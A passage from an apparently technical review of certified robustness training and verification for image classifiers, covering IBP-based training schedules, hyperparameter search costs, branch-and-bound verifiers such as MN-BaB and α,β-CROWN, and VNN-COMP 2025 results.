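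Smaller weights also shrink the network's ordinary values. Batch normalisation scales these values back up, along with the bounds, which undoes part of the benefit. In the first epoch of training CNN7 with batch normalisation, the bounds widened from the input to the last layer by a factor of about 12 million with Xavier initialisation and about 100,000 with the new initialisation (taking the reported logarithms as natural). A few epochs later, the two factors differed by only about two.

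The next change was to add batch normalisation after every layer except the last. Earlier networks had it after only some layers. Xu and colleagues' CNN7, for example, used it after the convolutions but not after the hidden fully connected layer. Subtracting the mean centres the ranges closer to zero, so fewer neurons are inactive. With full batch normalisation, the share of inactive neurons fell from 91% to 76%, and the share of active ones rose from 7% to 21%. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation each helped alone, but both together worked best.

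Finally, Shi and colleagues added two penalties to the loss during warm-up. The tightness penalty compares the average width dₖ of the ranges in hidden layer k with the average width d₀ at the input:

average over hidden layers of max(0, τ − d₀/dₖ)/τ

With the tolerance τ set to 0.5, a layer adds to the penalty only if its ranges are more than twice as wide as those at the input.

The balance penalty is based on a ratio computed for each layer: the sum of the midpoints of the active neurons' ranges, divided by the absolute value of the same sum for the inactive neurons. If the ratio is between 0.5 and 2, there is no penalty. If the active midpoints sum to 10 and the inactive ones to −40, the ratio is 0.25 and the layer's penalty is (0.5 − 0.25)/0.5 = 0.5. A similar term compares how much the two groups contribute to the variance of the midpoints.

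Both penalties have a weight of λ₀(1 − ε/ε_target), which falls to zero as ε reaches its target. A λ₀ of 0.5 worked for every MNIST and CIFAR-10 setting, and 0.1 worked for TinyImageNet, so the penalties need little extra tuning.

Shi and colleagues also tested the changes separately, training CNN7 five times for each combination. The table gives the average verified error on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

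| Changes to IBP training | 70 epochs | 160 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.18% | 69.43% |
| Batch normalisation after convolutions only | 71.12% | 69.21% |
| Batch normalisation after every hidden layer | 69.88% | 67.01% |
| The same, with new initialisation | 69.60% | 67.63% |
| The same, with both penalties but Xavier initialisation | 69.29% | 66.34% |
| All changes | 68.81% | 65.58% |

Batch normalisation accounts for 2.4 of the 3.9 percentage points gained over 160 epochs. The new initialisation helps only when combined with the penalties. Shi and colleagues suggest that the initialisation reduces the variance of the network's outputs, which can harm the early warm-up, when ε is small and the task is close to ordinary training.

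The changes make a short schedule workable, but even with all of them, going from 70 to 160 epochs reduced the error by another 3.2 points.

### How much time the shorter schedule saved

On CIFAR-10, the best of the five 160-epoch runs had a verified error of 65.03%, compared with 66.62% for Xu and colleagues after 2,000 epochs and 66.94% for Zhang and colleagues after 3,200. The five runs averaged 65.58%, which is also better than the earlier results, so the improvement does not depend on picking the best run. On TinyImageNet, the verified error was 82.36% after 80 epochs, compared with 84.14% for Xu and colleagues after 800.

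Much of the gain came from batch normalisation. Plain IBP with batch normalisation in every hidden layer reached a verified error of 67.01% on CIFAR-10 in 160 epochs, within half a point of Xu and colleagues' result. On TinyImageNet, it reached 82.84% in 80 epochs, better than the earlier record.

CROWN-IBP with loss fusion benefited less from the short schedule. Its verified error on CIFAR-10 was 69.67% after 160 epochs, even with full batch normalisation. The new initialisation and penalties made no significant difference to CROWN-IBP, perhaps because its linear bounds are already tight for both active and inactive neurons.

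Shi and colleagues timed each phase of training CNN7 on a single RTX 2080 Ti. In the table, "improved IBP" includes all three changes, and the phase columns give seconds per epoch.

| Dataset and method | ε = 0 | ε rising | ε at target | Whole run, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: IBP | none | 27.9 | 27.9 | 1,955 |
| MNIST: CROWN-IBP, fused | none | 49.6 | 27.9 | 2,388 |
| MNIST: improved IBP | none | 37.0 | 27.9 | 2,136 |
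| CIFAR-10: IBP | 30.0 | 54.8 | 54.8 | 8,748 |
| CIFAR-10: CROWN-IBP, fused | 30.0 | 78.5 | 54.8 | 10,641 |
| CIFAR-10: improved IBP | 64.0 | 64.0 | 54.8 | 9,512 |
| TinyImageNet: IBP | 282.2 | 431.4 | 431.4 | 34,362 |
| TinyImageNet: CROWN-IBP, fused | 282.2 | 663.8 | 431.4 | 36,687 |
| TinyImageNet: improved IBP | 500.4 | 500.4 | 431.4 | 35,270 |

The runs lasted 70 epochs on MNIST, 160 on CIFAR-10 and 80 on TinyImageNet. Because IBP and CROWN-IBP use ordinary training at ε = 0, comparing epoch times directly checks the estimate of 2T for an IBP step. On CIFAR-10, an IBP epoch took 1.8 times as long as an ordinary one. The ratio was 1.5 on TinyImageNet and about 2.6 for the two residual networks that Shi and colleagues timed on CIFAR-10.

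The improved method needs interval bounds for its penalties even while ε = 0, but that phase lasts only one epoch. The penalties make each CIFAR-10 epoch take 17% longer while ε rises, but the method drops them once ε reaches its target, so they add only 9% to the total training time.

Shi and colleagues put the total saving over earlier work at 20 to 60 times. The times they list for CIFAR-10 give a range of 17 to 58:

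| Method | Epochs | GPU time, seconds | Relative to improved IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP (Gowal and colleagues) | 3,200 | 161,984 | 17 |
| CROWN-IBP (Zhang and colleagues) | 3,200 | 365,152 | 38 |
| CROWN-IBP, fused (Xu and colleagues) | 2,000 | 209,448 | 22 |
| IBP with a modified activation (Lyu and colleagues) | 3,200 | 176,563 | 19 |
| CROWN-IBP with a modified activation (Lyu and colleagues) | 3,200 | 551,380 | 58 |
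| Improved IBP | 160 | 9,512 | 1 |

These ratios are approximate because the networks were not identical and Shi and colleagues multiplied the earlier runs' times by four to account for their use of four GPUs. Xu and colleagues' time also matches their measurements on GTX 1080 Ti cards, which are slower than the RTX 2080 Ti. The ratio of epochs, which avoids these problems, is 20 for the 3,200-epoch runs and 12.5 for Xu and colleagues.

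### Schedules in current use

Later methods adopted these changes, and their schedules are still far shorter than those from before 2021. The next table gives the schedules Mao and colleagues used for CTBENCH. They used batches of 256 images on MNIST and 128 on the other datasets.

| Setting | Epochs | Epochs with rising ε | Steps per epoch | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0.1 and 0.3 | 70 | 20 | 235 | 16,450 |
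| CIFAR-10 2/255 | 160 | 80 | 391 | 62,560 |
| CIFAR-10 8/255 | 240 | 120 | 391 | 93,840 |
| TinyImageNet 1/255 | 160 | 80 | 782 | 125,120 |

IBP training took 11,000 seconds on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, or about 0.12 seconds for each of its 93,840 steps. At that speed, a 3,200-epoch schedule would have taken 41 hours instead of three.

Schedules have become somewhat longer again since 2021. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Shi and colleagues used 160 epochs, and the original MTL-IBP experiments used 260. Mao and colleagues mostly followed the MTL-IBP schedules but shortened some to save time, including this one, which they cut to 240. On TinyImageNet, the total doubled from 80 to 160 epochs, and the warm-up grew from at most 20 to 80. The MNIST schedule has stayed at 70 epochs.

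Kaulen and colleagues tuned the length of the warm-up but kept the total number of epochs fixed. In the SABR settings they list for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, ε increases over 104 to 108 of the 160 epochs. On TinyImageNet, SABR did better with a shorter warm-up of 25 to 44 epochs. A slow increase in ε therefore still matters for some methods, even with better initialisation and batch normalisation.

### How many runs a grid search takes

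To tune each method, Mao and colleagues used a grid search, which tries combinations of listed values. For every certified training method, the grid included:

- six weights for L1 regularisation, a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, with a seventh for CIFAR-10 at 2/255;
- four weights for the bound-based loss relative to the ordinary loss, from 0.7 to 1;
- three training radii for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, equal to 1, 1.25 and 1.5 times the radius used for testing.

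A full grid for IBP therefore has 6 × 4 = 24 combinations in most settings and 7 × 4 × 3 = 84 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. MTL-IBP has three possible values for the coefficient that balances its two losses, which triples the IBP numbers. TAPS has six possible values for a factor that scales its gradient, which multiplies the IBP numbers by six.

Multiplying the number of combinations by the CTBENCH training times shows how long a full grid would take on one GPU:

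| Setting | IBP | MTL-IBP | TAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 2/255 | 84 runs, 12 days | 252 runs, 105 days | 504 runs, 642 days |
| CIFAR-10 8/255 | 24 runs, 3 days | 72 runs, 18 days | 144 runs, 55 days |
| TinyImageNet 1/255 | 24 runs, 19 days | 72 runs, 125 days | 144 runs, 467 days |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, an MTL-IBP run takes twice as long as an IBP run, but the full search takes six times as long because it also includes three times as many runs. Tuning an additional setting can therefore add more time than a slower training step does.

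Mao and colleagues may not have trained every combination, because they reduced the search where their experience suggested it was safe. Kaulen and colleagues put the CTBENCH search at up to 250 evaluations, close to the 252 for MTL-IBP but only half the full grid for TAPS. But some searches went beyond the listed values, since several of the best settings have no L1 regularisation and zero is not on the list. The number of runs for SABR and STAPS was not fixed in advance, because when many images seemed robust but had no certificate, Mao and colleagues enlarged the small box in steps of 0.1 until the results stopped improving.

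### Tuning for natural and certified accuracy together

Researchers can usually raise a network's natural accuracy, the share of unchanged images it classifies correctly, if they accept lower certified accuracy. Mao and colleagues tuned mainly for certified accuracy, which gives one network per method. Kaulen and colleagues argue that comparing single networks is misleading, because each result depends on which accuracy the researchers chose to favour. They looked instead for each method's Pareto front. A network is on the front if every other network found with higher accuracy on one measure has lower accuracy on the other.

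The search covered 12 settings for IBP, 13 for CROWN-IBP and 14 each for SABR and MTL-IBP. The settings included the learning rate, the optimiser, the training radius and the lengths of the ordinary phase and warm-up. A grid with three values for each of 12 settings would need 531,441 runs.

Kaulen and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new run based on the results so far:

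1. The program trains networks with 10 random combinations of settings and measures both accuracies.
2. It fits a statistical model for each accuracy, which estimates the result of untried combinations and how uncertain each estimate is.
3. It trains a network with the combination that it expects to improve the Pareto front most, then updates the models.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has trained 100 networks.

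They ran this search three times with different random seeds, so each method needed 300 training runs per benchmark. To avoid wasting runs on extreme trade-offs, they set minimums for natural and certified accuracy, such as 60% and 40% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. They used batches of 512 images to make better use of their H100 GPUs, although larger batches had reduced performance in preliminary tests.

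During the search, the program estimated certified accuracy from IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN bounds. Among the networks on the final fronts, these estimates ranked the IBP networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in the same order as the exact results. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the rank correlation with the exact results was only 0.33, so the search may have missed some of the best networks in that setting.

The table compares networks from these searches with the CTBENCH networks. Each pair of percentages gives natural accuracy, then certified accuracy.

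| Setting and method | Search, H100 hours | CTBENCH | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 2/255: IBP | 96 | 67.49%, 55.99% | 69.18%, 55.99% |
| CIFAR-10 2/255: CROWN-IBP | 318 | 67.60%, 57.11% | 76.33%, 60.94% |
| CIFAR-10 2/255: SABR | 227 | 77.86%, 63.61% | 80.15%, 64.44% |
| CIFAR-10 2/255: MTL-IBP | 237 | 78.82%, 64.41% | 79.87%, 64.54% |
| CIFAR-10 8/255: IBP | 159 | 48.51%, 35.28% | 50.98%, 35.35% |
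| CIFAR-10 8/255: CROWN-IBP | 457 | 48.25%, 32.59% | 52.47%, 34.41% |
| CIFAR-10 8/255: SABR | 297 | 52.71%, 35.34% | 56.06%, 34.26% |
| CIFAR-10 8/255: MTL-IBP | 340 | 54.28%, 35.41% | 54.18%, 35.27% |
| TinyImageNet: IBP | 758 | 26.77%, 19.82% | 32.12%, 21.60% |
| TinyImageNet: CROWN-IBP | 1,568 | 28.44%, 22.14% | 30.82%, 22.20% |
| TinyImageNet: SABR | 1,495 | 30.58%, 20.96% | 42.10%, 27.42% |
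| TinyImageNet: MTL-IBP | 1,577 | 35.97%, 27.73% | 39.75%, 30.67% |

Kaulen and colleagues describe the hours as the total time taken to find each front, which suggests that they cover all 300 runs. On that reading, an average IBP run on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 19 minutes, and the twelve searches together took about 7,500 hours, or ten months on a single H100. If the hours cover only one of the three searches, the total is three times as high. CROWN-IBP took the longest on CIFAR-10 because Kaulen and colleagues ran it there without loss fusion, which generally gave better networks.

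Tuning helped most on TinyImageNet, where SABR improved by 11.5 percentage points in natural accuracy and 6.5 in certified accuracy. The verifier also changed, from MN-BaB to αβ-CROWN, but this cannot explain the gains in natural accuracy. Improvements this large make it hard to trust comparisons between methods tuned to different degrees.

At the smaller radii, SABR gave the best networks for high natural accuracy and MTL-IBP the best for high certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, all four methods contributed to the combined front and differed only modestly. IBP and CROWN-IBP had the highest certified accuracy among networks with high natural accuracy. At this radius, a thoroughly tuned simple method can compete with newer ones, and tuning IBP took less than half as long as tuning MTL-IBP.

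Part of IBP's improvement came from giving the ordinary loss some weight, where Mao and colleagues had given it none. This weight was one of the most important settings in the larger search, and it worked best with longer ordinary and warm-up phases than earlier work had used. A search that changes one setting at a time could easily miss such a combination.

Fewer tuning runs would save time but lose some of the gains. Kaulen and colleagues measured progress by the area under each front in a plot of natural against certified accuracy. Going from 50 to 100 runs per seed increased this area by only 0.6% for IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but by 9% for SABR on TinyImageNet.

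Starting from settings that already work well takes much less computation. For comparison with their full search, Kaulen and colleagues took the published MTL-IBP settings for CIFAR-10 and trained 20 networks that differed only in the balance between the two losses. The full search used 15 times as many runs and gave a better front at 2/255, but a similar one at 8/255. The 20-run approach depends on earlier tuning, so it helps little on a new dataset.

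Most published results also look better than they would on new images, because researchers commonly tune on the test set. Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main experiments to compare their results with earlier work. They then repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. At 2/255, every resulting front was worse than the one from tuning on the test set. Training on fewer images may explain some of this gap.

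The search trains each combination of settings only once, so a combination can reach the front by chance. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the selected networks with three seeds, the accuracies had standard deviations of up to 0.5 percentage points, and some networks no longer belonged on the front. Training every combination several times during the search would reduce this effect, but they consider it computationally infeasible.

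## The cost of verifying the trained network

After training, a separate verification run measures the network's certified accuracy, usually with much tighter bounds than those used in the training loss. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, verification took at least as long as training for every certified training method that Mao and colleagues tested.

Tighter bounds can only help verification. A proof is valid whichever bounds it uses, and the jumps and local optima that make tight bounds hard to train with do not matter once the weights are fixed. Verification also handles far fewer images. A 160-epoch training run on CIFAR-10 processes 8 million images, while verification processes the 10,000 test images once. For the IBP network at 2/255, each image took about 1.5 milliseconds to train on and 13 seconds to verify.

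Some training methods depend on a tighter verifier after training. MTL-IBP, which mixes an adversarial loss with a small share of interval loss, leaves the interval bounds too loose to prove much. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, interval bounds certified 0.62% of test images on its network, while a tighter verifier certified 64.41%.

### Splitting unstable neurons into cases

The tightest verifiers in common use rely on branch and bound. For one image, the procedure is:

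1. The verifier computes a lower bound on each margin. If all the bounds are positive, the image is certified.
2. Otherwise, it picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem into two cases. In one, the neuron's input is at least 0 and the ReLU returns it unchanged. In the other, the input is at most 0 and the ReLU returns 0.
3. It bounds the margins again in each case and drops every case where they are all positive.
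4. It splits the remaining cases in the same way. The search ends when no cases remain, when the verifier finds an input with a negative margin, or when time runs out.

The network for the maximum of two inputs, which defeated the single-neuron relaxations, needs only one split. Let x₁ and x₂ range from 0 to 1, and let the margin be

m = 1.2 − x₂ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The margin m equals 1.2 minus the larger input, so it is never below 0.2. With the usual upper line for the ReLU, the verifier gets m ≥ 0.7 − ½(x₁ + x₂). This bound falls to −0.3, so the proof fails. After the verifier splits the ReLU into its two cases, the margin is 1.2 − x₁ when x₁ is larger and 1.2 − x₂ otherwise. Both are at least 0.2, so the verifier certifies the image.

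Often the verifier also has to use the condition that defines the case. Suppose x ranges from −1 to 1 and the margin is 2·ReLU(x) − x + 0.2, which equals |x| + 0.2. In the case x ≥ 0, the margin is x + 0.2, but CROWN's last step minimizes this over the whole box, including negative x, and gets −0.8. The verifier can tighten the bound by subtracting βx for some β ≥ 0. Since x is not negative in this case, the subtraction cannot raise the expression, so the minimum of x + 0.2 − βx over the box is still a valid lower bound. With β = 1, the bound is 0.2. In a deeper network, the condition concerns a hidden neuron, and the verifier subtracts β times that neuron's input during backward substitution.

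Each split can double the number of cases, so 20 splits can produce about a million. A verifier that bounds 1,000 cases per second would finish about 19 full levels of splits in 1,000 seconds, and doubling the time limit would add only one more level. Real searches usually need fewer cases than this worst case, because the verifier settles many cases early and fixing one neuron can make later neurons stable. Once a case has no unstable neurons left, the margins are linear and the verifier can solve it exactly. Branch and bound is therefore complete, so with unlimited time it would settle every image.

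### MN-BaB and α,β-CROWN

MN-BaB and α,β-CROWN both use branch and bound but tighten the bounds for each case differently. MN-BaB, which Mao and colleagues used, adds joint constraints on groups of neurons to the linear bounds. α,β-CROWN won the 2025 round of an annual verifier competition, and its developers describe it in the results report, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

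In α,β-CROWN, α stands for the slopes of the lower lines around unstable ReLUs, which the verifier adjusts by gradient steps for each image. In the last example, a slope of ½ gives 2 · ½x − x + 0.2 = 0.2, the exact minimum, without any split. The β stands for the multipliers on the split conditions. The verifier also adds cutting planes, extra linear constraints that exclude impossible combinations of neuron states. For smaller networks, it can pass the whole problem to a mixed integer programming solver, which handles on-off choices directly.

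These refinements make each case slower to bound, but they save time overall if tighter bounds close cases sooner, because closing a case early avoids all the splits below it. The developers report that a technique introduced in 2025, which discards impossible parts of a case and tightens the hidden bounds, cut the running time by more than half on one set of control problems.

### Quick bounds first, branch and bound on the rest

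To avoid wasting time on easy images, Mao and colleagues compute IBP and CROWN-IBP bounds first and run the branch-and-bound verifier MN-BaB only on images that neither certifies, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Misclassified images need no proof. For correctly classified images, they also search for a change that causes misclassification, using a PGD attack and the counterexamples that branch and bound finds.

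The next table shows the outcome of this process for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255. The counts come from the accuracies that Mao and colleagues report, assuming that each verifier's figure includes the images certified by quicker ones. "Undecided" images have neither a proof of robustness nor a known harmful change.

| Training method | Misclassified | IBP certifies | CROWN-IBP adds | MN-BaB adds | Harmful change found | Undecided |
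|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 3,251 | 5,422 | 35 | 142 | 1,139 | 11 |
| CROWN-IBP | 3,240 | 4,992 | 494 | 225 | 1,032 | 17 |
| SABR | 2,214 | 1,212 | 3,267 | 1,882 | 1,230 | 195 |
| TAPS | 2,556 | 2,822 | 2,192 | 1,113 | 1,182 | 135 |
| STAPS | 2,295 | 72 | 3,020 | 3,329 | 1,096 | 188 |
| MTL-IBP | 2,118 | 62 | 2,269 | 4,110 | 1,113 | 328 |

For the IBP network, interval bounds account for 97% of the certified images, and each of these proofs takes a small fraction of a second. For the MTL-IBP network, interval bounds account for about 1%, and 64% of the certified images need branch and bound.

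### Certification time beside training time

Mao and colleagues trained and verified each network on the same GPU, so the training and certification times in the following table can be compared directly. Each cell lists the training time first and the certification time second, both in seconds.

| Method | MNIST 0.1 | MNIST 0.3 | CIFAR-10 2/255 | CIFAR-10 8/255 | TinyImageNet 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
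| IBP | 2,100 / 2,500 | 2,600 / 32,000 | 12,000 / 130,000 | 11,000 / 19,000 | 67,000 / 4,900 |
| CROWN-IBP | 5,600 / 1,800 | 5,400 / 26,000 | 27,000 / 190,000 | 21,000 / 20,000 | 200,000 / 13,000 |
| SABR | 18,000 / 6,000 | 9,700 / 52,000 | 24,000 / 160,000 | 41,000 / 65,000 | 110,000 / 18,000 |
| TAPS | 38,000 / 6,000 | 7,100 / 47,000 | 110,000 / 110,000 | 33,000 / 40,000 | 280,000 / 15,000 |
| STAPS | 25,000 / 6,900 | 14,000 / 51,000 | 45,000 / 300,000 | 99,000 / 42,000 | 330,000 / 26,000 |
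| MTL-IBP | 6,800 / 6,800 | 5,500 / 44,000 | 36,000 / 270,000 | 22,000 / 56,000 | 150,000 / 5,100 |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, certifying the IBP network took 36 hours, almost 11 times as long as training it. On TinyImageNet, certification took 82 minutes, about a fourteenth of the training time.

The number of undecided images explains much of the variation in certification time. In 23 of the 30 runs, the certification time divided by that number is between 640 and 1,160 seconds, which is close to the time limit. This suggests that the verifier usually spends most of its time on images it never decides. For example, the IBP networks for MNIST had one undecided image at ε = 0.1 and 50 at ε = 0.3, and certification took 13 times as long at the larger radius.

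Some searches on undecided images must have ended before their full 1,000 seconds, unless the reported times leave something out. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, 328 undecided images at 1,000 seconds each would take 328,000 seconds, but the reported total is 270,000. On TinyImageNet, the MTL-IBP network had 76 undecided images, which would take 76,000 seconds, but the reported total is only 5,100.

Longer training and less verification work both contribute to the reversal on TinyImageNet. Training takes longer because the images are larger and the schedule has twice as many steps as the one for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. There are fewer images to verify because the IBP network classifies only 2,677 of the 10,000 correctly, compared with 6,749 on CIFAR-10. Of those 2,677, 1,982 are certified, 693 have a known harmful change, and two are undecided. The radius is also half as large, which tends to leave fewer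 neurons unstable, although Mao and colleagues do not report the share of unstable neurons on this dataset.

These differences do not account for all of the 130,000 seconds on CIFAR-10. The 11 undecided images account for at most 11,000 seconds. For the 142 images that only MN-BaB certified to account for the rest, they would have to have averaged more than 800 seconds each. That seems unlikely, since MN-BaB averaged at most 85 seconds on each of the 1,882 such images it certified for the SABR network. Some of the time may have gone to images with a harmful change that the PGD attack missed, but Mao and colleagues do not break the total down.

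### Fewer constraints in training, more work in verification

MTL-IBP certified 8.4 percentage points more images than IBP at 2/255, but its network took twice as long to verify. The interval loss has a weight of only 0.01 at this radius, so training does little to narrow the network's interval bounds, and the verifier has more unstable neurons to relax or split as a result.

The table gives Mao and colleagues' estimates of the share of unstable neurons on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The lower bound comes from 50 randomly perturbed copies of each image and the upper bound from interval bounds.

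| Training method | Lower bound | Upper bound | Difference | Undecided images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.97% | 1.26% | 0.29 | 11 |
| CROWN-IBP | 1.16% | 1.69% | 0.53 | 17 |
| TAPS | 1.00% | 1.68% | 0.68 | 135 |
| STAPS | 1.32% | 2.64% | 1.32 | 188 |
| SABR | 1.37% | 2.82% | 1.45 | 195 |
| MTL-IBP | 1.53% | 3.42% | 1.89 | 328 |

CNN7 has roughly 230,000 hidden neurons, so the upper bounds correspond to about 2,900 possibly unstable neurons for IBP and 7,900 for MTL-IBP. In either case, a verifier would have far too many on-off patterns to try them all. Verification succeeds because tight bounds usually determine the signs of the margins after a few splits.

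Ranking the networks by the difference between the two bounds gives the same order as ranking them by the number of undecided images. The difference includes neurons that interval bounds count as unstable although no sampled image switched them, so it partly measures how loose the interval bounds are. Mao and colleagues also note that the difference is larger for the newer methods, and that on those networks interval bounds miss more of the images that MN-BaB can certify. Six networks are a small sample, and certification time follows the pattern less closely. TAPS took less time than IBP, and STAPS took more than MTL-IBP.

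The networks also differ in their weights and accuracy, so the comparison alone doesn't show that unstable neurons cause the difficulty. ReluSplitter provides more direct evidence. This program makes some of a network's stable neurons unstable without changing the function the network computes, and its developers report that the same property then becomes harder to verify. The 2025 competition included a ReluSplitter benchmark, of which α,β-CROWN solved 77.7% and another verifier, PyRAT, solved 35.0%. These figures cover both original and rewritten networks, so they don't show how large the effect is.

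### Networks trained only with attacks

Adversarially trained networks take even more computation to verify. Mao and colleagues ran their verifier on the first ten test images for each network trained with PGD or EDAC. It certified none of the images within 1,000 seconds each, so they list these networks' certified accuracy as approximately zero.

Ten images are too few to establish that figure precisely. If a quarter of all images were certifiable, a random sample of ten would still contain none about one time in 18. A larger sample would take a long time to verify. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the attacks on the PGD-trained network failed for 7,241 test images. If the search for a proof ran out of time on every one, verifying the test set would take about 84 days on one GPU. Training the network took less than eight hours, and fully verifying the MTL-IBP network took about three days.

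The PGD-trained network may well be robust on many of these images, since it resisted attacks on 72.41% of the test set. The MTL-IBP network resisted attacks on only 67.69%, but the verifier can prove that it is robust on 64.41%.

### Larger networks at VNN-COMP

VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, tests how far current verifiers scale beyond CNN7. The figures here come from the 2025 round, and the organisers scheduled the next one for July 2026.

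Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. A verifier solves an instance by proving the property or finding a valid counterexample. The time limits within one benchmark can total at most six hours. Teams chose between cloud machines of equal price, and α,β-CROWN ran on a GPU with 24 GB of memory. It came first in the main track, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. The table gives the share of instances that each of the three solved on selected benchmarks.

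| Benchmark | Parameters | Instances | Limit per instance | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 116 s | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Two vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 100 s | 62.5% | 33.5% | 41.5% |
| Two ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 100 s | 64.5% | 56.0% | 43.0% |
| ResNet, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 100 s | 87.5% | 76.5% | 51.5% |
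| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | six hours for all 18 | 100% | no result | 77.8% |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every VGG16 instance but fewer than two thirds of the instances for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs, and the transformer benchmark already used shallow, narrow networks to make verification possible.

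Verification cost also depends on the property being checked. The VGG16 properties range from changes to a single pixel to changes across all 150,528 input values. VGG16's first layer has about 3.2 million neurons, but because its kernels are 3 × 3, one pixel can affect only 576 of them. Solving all 18 instances is therefore no evidence that α,β-CROWN could certify a normal ImageNet test set at the radii used in certified training.

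The share solved on the two ResNet benchmarks is not a certified accuracy, because the test images were filtered. The α,β-CROWN developers, who proposed both benchmarks, trained the networks with CROWN bounds and then removed the images that plain CROWN could certify. The remaining images are harder, so the verifier would solve a larger share of an unfiltered test set. The developers kept the CIFAR-100 instances with known adversarial examples, about 18% of the total, to check for false proofs.

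A fifth verifier, NNV, claimed proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances and came first on that benchmark under the strictest rule for accepting counterexamples. But α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29 of the 200 instances, so at least 19 of NNV's claims conflict with those counterexamples. Under a second rule, which allowed for small rounding differences between machines, 19 of NNV's answers counted as wrong and it scored zero. NNV's developers say that one of its methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, but it is unclear from the competition report whether NNV used that method here.

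The results do not show how often verifiers ran out of memory, because timeouts, crashes and answers of "unknown" all score zero and the tables do not separate them. Memory must still limit what a verifier can do, since computing full CROWN bounds between VGG16's first two layers would need a matrix of about 41 TB if every neuron were unstable. Branch and bound adds to the memory needed, because a GPU works efficiently only if it bounds many cases at once, and each case needs its own coefficients.

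### Shorter tests and their effect on comparisons

Kaulen and colleagues guided their tuning search with bounds that are quick to compute because exact verification takes too long to repeat for every network. CTBENCH's full tuning grid for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 includes 252 MTL-IBP runs. Training all 252 networks would take 105 days on one GPU, and verifying them at 270,000 seconds each would take more than two years.

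For a final comparison, quick bounds can change which method appears best. At 2/255, the results depend on the verifier as follows:

| Training method | Certified by IBP | By IBP or CROWN-IBP | By the full cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92% | 54.86% | 57.11% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% |

IBP ranks first and MTL-IBP last when the networks are verified with interval bounds alone, but the order reverses under branch and bound. Verifying with only the training bound therefore favours the method trained on that bound.

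Earlier papers used either MN-BaB or OVAL, both exact branch-and-bound verifiers, and the choice makes little difference to which images are certified. When Mao and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-10, their results differed on only 15 of 10,000 images at 2/255 and nine at 8/255. Running both certified slightly more images but took much longer.

The time limit matters more, and it affects some training methods more than others. With unlimited time, certified accuracy could rise by at most the share of undecided images, which is 3.28 percentage points for the MTL-IBP network and 0.11 for the IBP network. A shorter limit would therefore tend to make MTL-IBP look worse relative to IBP. Mao and colleagues point out that, because verification takes so much computation, papers often copy earlier results instead of recomputing them, even when the verifier and time limit were different. Part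 of a reported improvement can then come from more computation during verification.

Testing fewer images saves time without changing the verifier but makes the result less precise. Müller and colleagues used the first 1,000 test images for PRIMA, and Lyu and colleagues used 100 for some of their tests. At a certified accuracy near 64%, the sampling error is about ±3 percentage points for 1,000 images and ±9 for 100. Both are larger than the 0.8-point difference between SABR and MTL-IBP at 2/255.

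Testing every network on the same images reduces the sampling error of a comparison, because networks tend to succeed and fail on the same ones. Of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, all six certified networks at 2/255 succeeded on 4,311 and none succeeded on 2,350. These images do not affect the differences between methods, so only the remaining third contributes to the error. A paper that tests on 1,000 images and compares the result with a published figure for all 10,000 loses this reduction.
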